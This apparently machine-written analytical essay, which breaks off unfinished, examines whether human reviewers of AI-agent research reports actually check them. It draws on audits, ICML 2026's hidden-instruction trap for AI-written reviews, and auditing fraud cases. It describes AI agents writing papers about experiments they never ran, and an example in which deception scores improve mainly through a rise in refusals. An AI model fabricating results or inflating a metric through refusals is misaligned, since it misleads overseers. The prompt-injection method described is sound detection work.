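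Getting that information may require more than reading the report. Liu and colleagues cite an audit of AI research systems by Luo and colleagues, in which auditors who saw only the finished manuscript judged correctly 53.7% of the time. When they also had files from the research process, they were right 81.5% of the time. If half the manuscripts were flawed, responsiveness was about 7 points with the manuscript alone and 63 points with the files added.

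Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites gave badges to users who reviewed many posts, and some users approved everything. The sites then added posts with a known correct verdict, called audits, to the ordinary queue to test whether reviewers were responding to what the posts said. An answer on Meta Stack Exchange (2014), a forum about how the sites work, reports that almost everyone who gamed the system for a badge failed an audit and then stopped reviewing or reformed. Users were still finding spam that reviewers had approved in the month or so between the introduction of the badges and the audits.

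This is one user's account, not a controlled comparison, and temporary bans for failing audits probably caused much of the effect. Obviously bad posts are also much easier to recognise than flawed experiments. The list of common questions on Meta Stack Exchange includes what to do when a review is obviously an audit, so reviewers could identify at least some audits.

Responsiveness is easy to fake if the person or system that decides which work is flawed also judges by appearance, like the second reader who looked only at the writing in reports. AI reviewers can make this mistake. Liu and colleagues cite BadScientist, a study in which AI agents wrote papers about experiments they never ran. Some AI reviewing systems accepted up to 82% of these papers, and some reviewers raised integrity concerns but still gave passing scores. If the manager used such a system to decide which reports were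 flawed, a person could match many of its verdicts by approving every report that looked complete.

Authors' ratings of their reviewers create a different problem, because authors tend to rate a review higher when it recommends acceptance. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* compared 418 pairs of reviews, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews in each pair were of the same paper, were rated by the same author, were similar in length, and had received about equal ratings from people other than the authors. Authors gave the favourable reviews an average of 4.65 out of 7 and the unfavourable ones 3.24. This 1.4-point difference is two and a half times the gain from padding.

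Quorum uses authors' ratings to decide which reviewers to invite. A helpfulness rating of 5 adds 3 points to a reviewer's reputation, while a rating of 1 or 2 subtracts 5. If authors there behave like those at NeurIPS, the system will favour lenient reviewers. An editor can flag a poor report, which makes the reviewer lose credit for it and 20 points of reputation, but someone has to notice the problem first. Ozer's simulation of the journal doesn't test this risk, because its reviewers always base their recommendations on a paper's quality, with some random error.

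### Whether paying reviewers makes them careless

Money might also affect reviewers who have no figures to inflate. Bravo, Squazzoni and Takács tested this in *Does incentive provision increase the quality of peer review?*, using 136 students and a game that imitates publishing. In the game, an editor receives 10 units of money and decides how much to invest in an author. The investment triples before reaching the author, who decides how much to return. A reviewer sees how the author behaved last time and gives a negative, neutral or positive rating, which the next editor sees before investing.

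| Reviewer's pay | Average investment | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer in the game | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Nothing | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| Fixed fee of 10 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Same as the editor's earnings | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Same as the author's earnings | 4.5 | 4.8 |

Among the games with reviewers, those that paid them a fixed fee did worst. The fee seems to have made reviewers more lenient. Authors who received positive ratings from unpaid reviewers, or from reviewers who earned the same as the editor, had returned about a third of their money on average. Those rated positively by the other two groups had returned a quarter or less. Bravo and colleagues suggest that payment turned a favour to others into a matter of self-interest.

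The evidence for this is thin. Each row of the table comes from a single group of 27 or 28 students who played with one another for thirty rounds, so one unusually cooperative group could have produced much of the difference. The reviewers were also shown exactly how much each author had returned, so the game provides little evidence about whether payment makes people check less. Linking pay to the editor's earnings did nearly as well as no pay, but such a scheme requires someone to learn soon how good the work was.

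A field experiment at the *Journal of Public Economics* had a better result. Ozer reports that Chetty, Saez and Sándor found that cash made referees faster without reducing their intrinsic motivation, and that social incentives worked especially well with tenured professors. Nathan (2014) concludes that small changes in journals' policies could speed up review substantially at little cost. The journal could reward speed directly because it wanted speed and could measure it, whereas the manager wants scrutiny, which her log doesn't measure.

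### Which kinds of accountability help

People may also check more if they expect to justify their decisions. Researchers have studied this as a remedy for automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for oneself. In a flight simulation that Skitka describes in *Automation*, students with a computer aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.2.

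Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and varied how accountable they were for their performance, but this made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only when they analysed the results afterwards, and it may just mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) likewise reports the benefit for people who felt accountable, and a manager will find that feeling much harder to create than a rule.

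*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed a large body of research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes it worse. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. It helps when people know before they decide that they will have to answer to an audience they respect, don't know what that audience thinks, and feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

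When people know what their audience wants, they may supply it. In *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising staff in a simulated meeting, accountability sometimes led people to emphasise the information most acceptable to those they answered to, rather than the most accurate. Hall (2015) also lists flawed performance evaluations among the harms researchers have linked to accountability.

A bonus for good log figures is nearly the opposite of what Tetlock recommends. The researcher knows what the manager wants to see, such as ten minutes and three comments per report. If the manager questions him about an approval a month later, he will already have a decision to defend. She would do better to tell him in the morning that a colleague he respects will discuss a few of the reports with him before his verdicts become final, without revealing the colleague's opinion of them. She should also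 test this arrangement before relying on it. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis, another field where the truth can take years to emerge, calls accountability "no panacea" and recommends carefully controlled field trials.

### When careless review and approval-seeking research sustain each other

Authors respond to rewards too, and their response can make careful review harder to sustain. Liu and colleagues model this as a game between authors and reviewers. Authors choose between exploratory research and research designed to win approval. Reviewers choose between checking carefully and judging by cheap signs of merit. In the main example an acceptance is worth 1 to the author, and the other inputs are:

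| | Exploratory work | Approval-seeking work |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the author | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Chance of acceptance after careful review | 65% | 45% |
| Chance of acceptance after quick review | 45% | 65% |

If all reviews are careful, exploratory work earns its author 0.45 on average and approval-seeking work earns 0.35. As quick reviews spread, the balance shifts. Reviewers face a similar choice, because more approval-seeking work means a heavier load, and a heavier load makes careful checking more costly:

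author's gain from seeking approval = −0.1 + 0.4 × share of quick reviews

reviewer's gain from reviewing quickly = −0.2 + 0.4 × share of approval-seeking authors

Authors therefore prefer to seek approval when more than 25% of reviews are quick, and reviewers prefer to be quick when more than half of authors seek approval. If both shares are above these thresholds, each group's behavior reinforces the other's until all the work is approval-seeking and all the reviews are quick. If both are below, the same process leads to exploratory work and careful reviews. If only one is above, the outcome depends on the starting point and on which group adapts faster.

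The acceptance rate is 65% in both final states, so a manager who watched only that figure could not tell them apart. Liu and colleagues assume that an accepted approval-seeking paper is worth 60% as much to science as an accepted exploratory one, so the value of accepted work per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39. They chose these numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data. If approval-seeking papers were worth 20% more than exploratory ones, the state with quick reviews would be better. The cycle breaks if extra work doesn't make careful review harder, for instance because the number of reviewers grows or claims become easier to verify.

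Careful review is harder to maintain when papers are easier to produce. In one version of the model, each approval-seeking author submits two papers for every one from an exploratory author. A community that starts with careful review then no longer keeps it, even though the reviewers have done nothing wrong. AI agents could have the same effect by making reports easier to write.

In the main example, an institution can end the bad cycle by having outside experts carefully review more than 75% of submissions, or by rewarding reviewers by more than 0.2 for careful work. The reward can be temporary, but the old habits return if it ends too early. When 80% of authors seek approval and 80% of reviews are quick, a reward of 0.3 must last 43 units of the model's time, which don't correspond to days or months.

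The model assumes that only careful reviewers receive the reward. Suppose instead that the institution pays for the signs of careful review, and that a quick reviewer can fake them at a cost of e. If the reward s is larger than e, the quick reviewer collects it too and keeps s − e. The reward then favours careful review only by the cost of the fakery:

effective reward = the smaller of s and e

If an AI model can write convincing comments and questions at a cost of 0.05, the effective reward can't exceed 0.05, however much the institution pays, so it can't reach the 0.2 needed to end the cycle. A larger bonus would only make faking more profitable. The institution would have to make the signs harder to fake or pay for something that a reviewer can't produce without examining the work, such as finding planted flaws.

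## Documented cases of faked review

Liu and colleagues' model predicts that people will fake the signs of careful review when faking is easy. In three recent cases, at a machine-learning conference, an accounting firm and a bank, people left records that misrepresented how they had worked. These cases are evidence that faking happens and of the forms it takes, but they can't establish how common it is, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unnoticed.

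### AI-written reviews at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers in 2026, nearly four times as many as in 2023. To find enough reviewers, it required many authors to review other people's submissions. ICML had two policies on AI in reviewing. The conservative policy banned large language models at every stage. The permissive one let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. ICML applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

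Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, announced that 506 of these reviewers had used AI in 795 reviews. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers that 398 of the reviewers had submitted. The other 108 were not reviewing in return for a submission of their own. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because the test had flagged more than half of their reviews.

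The organisers had hidden an instruction in each paper's file for AI models to include two particular phrases in any review they wrote. A model would read the instruction, but a person wouldn't see it. The organisers had picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000. Their method was based on *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025).

Random phrases protect innocent reviewers better than a detector that looks for typical AI wording, which may accuse the same person repeatedly because of how that person writes. Suppose a human review happens to contain eight of the 170,000 phrases. The chance that both phrases chosen for that paper are among the eight is about 1 in 500 million:

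(8 ÷ 170,000) × (7 ÷ 169,999) ≈ 0.000000002

If all of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban contained eight of the phrases, the chance of any false match would be about 1 in 10,000, the same figure the chairs give. A detector that wrongly flagged one human review in a thousand would have led to about fifty false accusations. A person also checked each match in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it.

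### Why 1% is probably an undercount

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews and 1.5% of those under the ban. The true share is almost certainly higher, because the test detects AI use only when a reviewer gives the paper's file to a model and the model's wording ends up in the review. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the test may catch only some of the most careless cases. Models also sometimes ignored the hidden text, but most followed it more than 80% of the time in the chairs' tests, so correcting for this alone would raise the count only to about 1,000.

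Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, estimated AI use at the conference in two other ways. They gave reviewers an anonymous survey and ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed.

| Method | What it counts | Result under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | Reviews containing both phrases | 1.5% of reviews |
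| Anonymous survey | Reviewers who admit using AI at any stage | 22.5% of reviewers |
| Pangram | Reviews classed as AI-generated or mixed | about 48% of reviews |

The survey result is the easiest to compare with the enforcement figures. The test caught 506 people, about 4.5% of the reviewers under the ban. In the survey, 165 of the 732 respondents under the ban (22.5%) admitted using AI, even though the survey excluded those already caught. Only about 7% of reviewers responded, and those with awards for good reviewing were more likely to do so. Kim and colleagues adjusted for the awards and got 23.3%. The Pangram figure is less certain because the program can misjudge who wrote a text.

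Agarwal and colleagues say they judged neither the quality of the flagged reviews nor the reviewers' intentions. The figure of 795 is therefore a count of broken agreements, not of rubber-stamped reviews. One reviewer may have studied a paper for hours and had AI write up the notes, while another may never have opened it. The AI may also have done some checking. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws. But a pasted AI review, even a correct one, doesn't give an editor a specialist's independent judgement.

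### Length and comments when text costs nothing

Even a referee with nothing to say once had to spend time typing a review. At 40 words a minute, a 424-word review takes more than ten minutes to type. AI can write one almost instantly, so a review's length no longer guarantees that the referee spent even that long on it.

AI-written reviews also tend to be longer. Baumann and colleagues found that the ICLR 2026 reviews labelled fully AI-generated averaged 507 words, compared with 424 for the rest. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), every model tested wrote substantially longer reviews than people did. But lengths vary so much within each group that, based on Baumann and colleagues' figures, a randomly chosen AI review would be longer than a randomly chosen review from the other group only about 60% of the time. A manager therefore can't use length to identify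 pasted reviews, and a minimum length would be easier to meet by pasting a review than by writing one.

Comment density has the same weakness. Comment topics may be slightly more informative. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared 9,000 human-written ICLR reviews with 9,000 AI-written ones. The AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility and 84% more likely to comment on scalability, while the human reviews were 58% more likely to criticise clarity. A reviewer can ask almost any author about reproducibility or scalability without reading far. Complaints about clarity more often come from someone who tried to follow the argument and got stuck, although a model can easily imitate such complaints.

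The comments in an AI-written review may also have little to do with the verdict. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, GPT gave ICLR papers an average score of 6.8 and two other models gave 7.9, far above the human average of 4.3. Yet the AI-written reviews that people submitted to ICLR had an average score of 4.43, close to the 4.13 in human-written reviews. Many reviewers may have chosen the score themselves and had AI write reasons for it, though this is only a guess because the two studies involved different models and papers. Some people in the ICML survey did describe using AI to justify a decision already made, which they considered inappropriate.

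AI makes review time harder to interpret too. In the survey, 76% of the reviewers who used AI said it saved them time, and about as many said it improved their reviews. Most said they had checked its output very or extremely carefully. If they are right, a careful reviewer with AI help may finish nearly as fast as someone who pastes in an AI-written review without reading it.

Area chairs, who oversee reviewers, also use AI. Of the 160 in the survey, 75 had used it for their work at the conference, often to combine the views of several reviewers. An area chair may therefore base a recommendation partly on an AI summary of AI-written reviews.

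### The trial of the two AI policies

ICML also tested how its policies affected reviews. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the conservative policy and left 15,191 under the permissive one. Kim and colleagues compared the results:

| | AI banned | Limited AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
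| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |
| Area chairs' quality rating (standardised) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Half the difference in ratings disappeared after Kim and colleagues adjusted for length, which fits the earlier finding that people give padded reviews higher ratings.

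The organisers also randomly assigned some reviewers to one policy or the other. On 940 papers that had reviews from both groups, the permissive group wrote 199 more characters than the group under the ban, but the two groups' scores and quality ratings were practically the same.

The trial doesn't rule out an effect of AI use on verdicts, because many reviewers in both groups used AI. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram classed 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy, a difference of only about 13 reviews in every 100. If AI writing does change scores, the two groups' scores would differ by only about an eighth of that effect, so the trial could have missed an effect of half a point on the six-point scale. This rough calculation assumes that the policy affected scores only through writing that Pangram can recognise.

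A difference of that size would matter because earlier studies found higher scores in AI-assisted reviews. Those studies compared people who chose to use AI with people who didn't, so they can't separate the effect of AI from the leniency of the people who use it.

### Objections to the hidden text

Some reviewers objected when the NeurIPS conference used hidden text later in 2026. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer argues that setting a trap on the presumption of bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Auer at first rejected a paper in which he found the hidden text, because he thought its authors had planted it to influence AI reviewers. NeurIPS has told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers. Nihar Shah, who helped develop the method and led its use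 at ICML, reports overwhelming support from researchers who were tired of pasted reviews.

Saha and colleagues (2026) raise another objection in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They argue that a ban enforced by detection mostly catches careless violators and encourages determined ones to hide their AI use better. If so, the 506 reviewers are a poor sample of those who broke the rule, and fewer detections next year wouldn't necessarily mean that fewer people broke it.

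Besides the reviewers, any co-authors on the 497 papers lost their submissions. The penalty also didn't address the workload that many survey respondents gave as a reason for relying on AI more than they had intended.

ICLR planned to use AI detectors for its 2026 conference only to decide which reviews to examine, and to penalise reviewers for false claims or invented references, whether or not AI had written them. This policy targets bad reviewing directly, but someone has to check the claims. A vague review with no false statements could still pass.

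### Backdated sign-offs at Deloitte Canada

Auditors record each step of checking a company's accounts in a document called a work paper. The person who did the work signs it, and a reviewer signs to confirm the review. The signature dates help an inspector establish whether the review came after the work, and whether both came before the audit firm issued its opinion on the accounts.

Until November 2016, Deloitte Canada's software let auditors choose the date of a sign-off. An update then made the software take the date from the computer's clock, and some auditors began to change the clock.

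The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of companies listed in the United States, fined Deloitte Canada $350,000 on 29 September 2021 and required better procedures and more training. According to the order, quoted in Going Concern's *Deloitte Canada Fined $350,000 By the PCAOB For Fudging Audit Workpapers*, staff backdated sign-offs in at least six audits and two quarterly reviews over 16 months. Some also deleted sign-offs and replaced them so that the reviewer's date would come after the preparer's. Deloitte neither admitted nor denied the findings.

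The PCAOB counted only work that fell under its own standards. Canada's audit regulator, CPAB, had issued its *Order* (2021) a day earlier, covering 29 clients. The *Settlement Agreement* between the firm and CPA Ontario, the province's accounting body, is the fullest account and covers both private and public companies. It records 930 backdated sign-offs by at least 35 people in at least 39 audits. The firm agreed to pay CPA Ontario a fine of C$900,000 and C$695,000 in costs.

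A quality check often prompted the backdating. CPAB describes a Deloitte program that searched the work papers for missing sign-offs and for inconsistencies, such as a reviewer signing before the preparer. After running it, a team member would tell colleagues, including partners, to add the missing sign-offs and backdate them.

The false dates don't prove that nobody had reviewed the work. The auditors said they had wanted to record when they had actually done the work, and Deloitte concluded that the backdating had not compromised its audits. CPA Ontario's investigators found that many of the dates did not match when the auditors had finished the work. In more than half of the backdating they identified, auditors signed off after the firm had issued its audit report but used a date before it. CPA Ontario also criticised the basis for Deloitte's conclusion, because the firm's second reviewers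 had not rated the importance of 731 of the 930 sign-offs.

### Signing too early and reporting too few hours

Auditing researchers use the term "premature sign-off" for when an auditor signs off a step without finishing it. The sign-off can carry the correct date, so tamper-proof timestamps wouldn't prevent this. Suppose an auditor has to compare 25 invoices with delivery records, but compares only ten and signs at 4 p.m. The signature has the correct time but falsely certifies that the step was finished. Similarly, a researcher who approves a report without reading it can leave an accurate timestamp on a review that never happened.

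Auditors can also report fewer hours than they worked, usually to appear to be within budget. If an auditor spends ten hours on work budgeted for seven and reports seven, a thorough job looks quick on record. A manager who uses that record to plan next year's audit will again allow seven hours, and a colleague who can't work three unpaid hours will have to leave something out. Reported hours can therefore understate review time as well as overstate it, depending on whether reviewers gain more by looking fast or by looking thorough.

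### How the backdating came to light

Many people at Deloitte knew about the backdating or could have foreseen it. Staff at the firm's national office had realised before the update that auditors could change their clocks. According to CPA Ontario, they considered explicitly warning against it but chose not to, partly because they feared spreading the idea. In early 2017 two partners learned of the practice and told their own teams to stop, but didn't tell the firm's leaders.

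The backdating came to light in February 2018, when another partner complained to senior staff about an office in a different province. Within weeks Deloitte found a way to stop staff from changing their clocks, although at least one partner continued backdating until May.

The computers had logged clock changes, but the logs went back six months at most and showed only how long a clock had been wrong, not when anyone had done the audit work. Investigators found most of the cases by searching about 83,000 emails, a method that could find backdating only if people had written about it. Deloitte reported 25 people to CPA Ontario, whose own investigators raised the number to 35.

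### Simulated typing at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees of its wealth and investment management unit in May 2024. The bank said in regulatory filings that they had faked keyboard activity to create the "impression of active work", according to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024). Tom's Guide's *Wells Fargo fires over a dozen employees for faking mouse movements* reports that the filings don't explain how the bank caught them.

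The stated reason for the dismissals concerns typing, so the case is evidence about activity logs and doesn't show whether anyone approved work unread. It is still relevant to a manager who wants to measure review time. She might count only the minutes with typing or mouse movement, to exclude time when a report is merely open. The dismissals suggest that people can fake this activity too, as the patent examiner with the mouse mover apparently did. The measure would also penalise honest reviewers, since someone who spends twenty minutes thinking about a graph may not touch the keyboard.

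### What exposed the faking

| | ICML 2026 | Deloitte Canada | Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the record contained | Review text and scores | Names and dates of sign-offs | Computer activity |
| Who knew | Possibly only the reviewer | Dozens of auditors, including partners | Not made public |
| What exposed it | Phrases planted in advance | A colleague's complaint, then emails | Not made public |
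| Whether the record alone could have exposed it | Not reliably | Not from the dates, though clock logs revealed some recent cases | Unknown |

The ICML chairs could prove AI use because, before reviewing began, they had arranged for it to leave a trace in the reviews. Without that trace, they would have had only grounds for suspicion. At Deloitte, backdating made the files look more orderly, so an inspector who checked only whether the dates were complete and in sequence would have rated the altered files above the unaltered ones.

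Deloitte's auditors also needed one another's help, which left witnesses and emails. The researcher with forty reports can approve them unread without involving anyone. To check on him, the manager would need a record kept for another purpose, such as the file server's log of who opened which data. If he comments that he checked an experiment's raw results and the log shows he never opened them there, she has good reason to ask how he did it, since he may have used a copy that a colleague sent him.

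## Asking reviewers to explain what they approved

The manager could also ask the researcher to explain how the agents ran an experiment he approved. The researcher will probably struggle if he scrolled to the approval button without reading the report, but he should be able to answer if he read it carefully, even if he took only four minutes and wrote no comments.

Bodkin and colleagues, who measured the fall in comments per line in open-source AI projects, want AI companies to make such questioning a condition of continuing their research. In their proposed "comprehension audit", independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of work, and the work would stop if those people failed. Other proposals for pausing AI development depend on what models can do, how they behave or how much computing power a company uses. As far as Bodkin and colleagues know, none of these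 requires evidence that staff understand what they are building.

### How a comprehension audit works

The auditors join the company for several months, with access to its code, experiments and plans. They choose a contribution, a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a completed experiment and its conclusion. A contribution can involve hundreds of agent runs, so forty reports on one training method might count as one. The people who directed the work and accepted its results are accountable for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

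The audit then has these steps:

1. The auditors study the design, code, results and decision records without telling the team.
2. They call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to learn what they should already have known. If the team doesn't meet in time, its work goes on hold.
3. For up to about ninety minutes, the team answers questions aloud. People may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers. They must say if an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work.
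4. The auditors grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.
5. The team can appeal to a review board, but any restrictions stay in force in the meantime.
6. After a failure, the company pauses development and any release that depends on the work until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases.

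The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, the behaviour of the code and the process it followed, but only "familiarity" with the findings and the analysis of results. Nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field generally knows.

For each question, only one person on the team needs to be able to answer. This is reasonable for collaborative research, but it means a team can pass even if the person who clicked "approve" understood nothing. To find out what the researcher understood, the manager would have to question him alone.

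### Two invented audits

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which an AI model drafted and they edited. In one, a team has built a program that trains many versions of a model, scores them and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team leader explains the design well. When asked what happens if a training run stops early, he says the program leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague opens the code and finds that the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody in the room knows whether an unfinished run has ever won, and the team fails.

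In this story, somebody had reviewed every code change, and review latency was normal. But the auditors picked this team because its output had tripled while comments per line fell, so the log helped them decide where to look.

The other case is more worrying for anyone who relies on research claims. An engineer sees a six-point swing on one benchmark, lists three possible causes, reruns the test with a new random seed on a different machine and reports the second result. Under questioning, the engineer can't justify dropping the first result. The team still passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because the engineer understood what had happened and could discuss the problem. The grading rules separate errors of scientific judgement from failures of understanding, partly to give people less reason to hide their mistakes.

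By the same rules, the researcher could approve the claim "this training method reduces deception" on inadequate evidence and still pass if he could discuss the weaknesses when asked. The audit also requires the least depth on findings and analysis, where Bowkis and colleagues expect human judgement to be least reliable.

### How many audits, and at what cost

The auditors can examine only a sample of the work. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues give the number of audits needed:

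| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These figures assume that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they recognised it only 70% of the time, the chance of finding at least one failure in 22 audits at a 10% failure rate would drop from 90% to about 80%. Even with perfect auditors, 22 passes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 13%.

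No company has tried the method yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take two full-time auditors about three months. They estimate 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, or about 52 hours per audit, not counting the time to train the auditors and set up their access. That may be practical for a major result, but not for each of forty reports a day.

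They acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too easy. The company could check this by giving the same audit to a few people who had read only a summary of the work. If those people also passed, the audit would be too easy.

The pilot's target of 90% agreement between auditors is also easy to meet, since two auditors who each passed a random 95% of topics would reach it.

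### A minimum level of understanding

The audit builds on an idea from Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, a paper on how much people must understand to oversee AI. They argue that as people delegate more reasoning to AI, their understanding can fall below the threshold needed for meaningful oversight. A person below that threshold can still approve work, but can't tell when to refuse it or what has gone wrong.

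Lin and colleagues say that an overseer needs three abilities, and that strength in one can't make up for lacking another. For the researcher, verification would mean finding an unsupported step in a report on deception. Reconstruction would mean rebuilding the argument from the data without the agent's summary. Boundary awareness would mean noticing that essential evidence is missing and referring the decision to someone else.

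Lin and colleagues recommend testing these abilities periodically without AI help. Software engineers, for example, would diagnose deliberately inserted bugs, and doctors would review patient charts with inserted errors. These planted-flaw tests measure whether people can find errors as well as explain the work. Bodkin and colleagues' audit relies on explanation alone, but it adds features that Lin and colleagues leave out, including independent auditors, grades and a rule for stopping work.

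Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below some threshold, but they argue for this without measuring it and don't say where the threshold lies. If oversight instead weakens gradually, there is no natural pass mark, and auditors will have to decide how much understanding to require.

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that the right level of understanding also depends on its purpose. It distinguishes understanding a phenomenon from understanding how an AI generates its outputs. The researcher might know exactly how the agents ran their experiments but know too little about deception to judge the conclusion.

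Some jobs may require more understanding than one person can manage. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), someone who approves an agent's actions must judge each decision as an expert, anticipate unintended results, and keep track of the agent's goals, plan and earlier actions. Current software isn't designed to support this. When a job is too demanding, Lin and colleagues recommend redesigning the work, narrowing the person's role, or giving the responsibility to someone who can carry it. If the researcher can't understand forty reports a day, it is more useful to give him ten than to fail him in an audit.

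### Preparing for the questions

People who expect an audit can study for it. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, unscripted follow-up questions and records made at the time of the work to expose cramming. They also want failures to have no effect on anyone's performance review, so that people have little reason to cheat.

The company would still have a strong reason to coach its staff, because a failure can delay a release. AI also makes cramming much faster, since an agent could brief a team on its own code the evening before. Follow-up questions would expose some of this, as in the story of the unfinished training runs. But the auditors have to judge what people understood weeks earlier from what they can explain today, and they may have few records to help them.

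The manager can avoid this problem by asking her questions before an approval takes effect. If the researcher then studies the report to prepare, he is doing the review she wanted.

Routine questions can also become a formality. Lin and colleagues warn that people will answer with the least effort that satisfies the requirement if their organisation rewards speed. They suggest asking questions only some of the time and making them specific to the work. They would also count time spent reconstructing the reasoning as good performance, but that would give people a reason to inflate that time.

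Bodkin and colleagues expect people to check more carefully if they know they may be audited. They cite Mosier and colleagues' flight simulations, but in those simulations only the pilots who felt accountable checked more.

### Authors who explain their papers on video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced a rule for its 2027 meeting that requires people to explain their work. It did so because, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, people can now use AI to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problem or the solution.

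STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a 20- to 30-minute video for each paper, in which a visible author presents the results, the main ideas of the proofs and the difficulties. AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

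Huiberts (2026) writes in *The STOC Video* that STOC began asking authors for videos in 2020 because of COVID, and that the videos let people see talks without travelling. Reviewers can now use them as evidence of the authors' understanding.

The rule tests less than an audit does, because an author can rehearse the talk, record it several times and work from an AI-written script, and nobody can interrupt with a follow-up question. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, so there would be between 555 and 833 hours of video to watch, or about six to eight hours for each of the 99 programme committee members if they shared the videos out. It is too early to say whether the rule works, because authors will not receive decisions until February 2027.

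The rule applies to authors, not reviewers. STOC's reviewers may also use AI, but they must disclose how they used it and judge the work themselves. They don't have to show that they understood the papers they accepted. A conference could ask them to, for instance by having a committee member question a reviewer for five minutes about a paper's main proof.

### Whether people who can explain the work catch its flaws

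Reviewers can't catch some errors unless they understand the experiment. A reviewer who doesn't know what the control group was can't notice that it was the wrong one. But someone who understands an experiment may never have checked it for errors. If the researcher designed the forty experiments himself, he could explain how they worked without opening the reports.

There seems to be no direct test of whether people who explain a piece of research well are more likely to catch its flaws. Neither Bodkin and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues offer one. Software researchers have long been interested in a similar question (Dunsmore, 2000, *The role of comprehension in software inspection*). In one software experiment, programmers who found more defects in a piece of code were also more successful at adding unrelated features to it afterwards. This suggests that understanding code and finding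 its defects are related, but the experiment tested whether programmers could change the code, not whether they could explain it. The programmers also reported that searching for defects helped them understand the code, so the search may have produced the understanding.

Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers learned a new software library, some of them with AI. Those with AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. Here too, the group with weaker understanding was also worse at finding errors, but this doesn't show that within a group the people who explained the library best found the most bugs.

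The manager's company could test whether reviewers who explain a report well are also more likely to catch its flaws. It could give reviewers a report with a planted flaw, record their verdicts, and then ask them about parts of the experiment that the flaw doesn't affect. If the correlation between good answers and catching the flaw is 0.3, a test with about 85 reviewers would have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation. Until someone runs such a test, a good explanation is evidence that the reviewer knows the work, but only indirect evidence that he checked it.

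A poor explanation is more informative. If the researcher can't say what the agents compared, he can hardly have judged whether the comparison supports the claim. But a bad answer could also come from nerves, weak command of the language or having read forty similar reports. Bodkin and colleagues tell auditors to allow for anxiety, disability and fluency, and to repeat each answer back to check that they have understood it.

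### Three questions about one experiment

Suppose the summary of a report reads: "After training, the share of deceptive answers on our 500-question test fell from 30% to 12%." The full report includes this table:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 150 | 60 |
| Honest answers | 340 | 240 |
| Refusals to answer | 10 | 200 |

The manager asks an expert in the researcher's field to write three questions and judge the answers:

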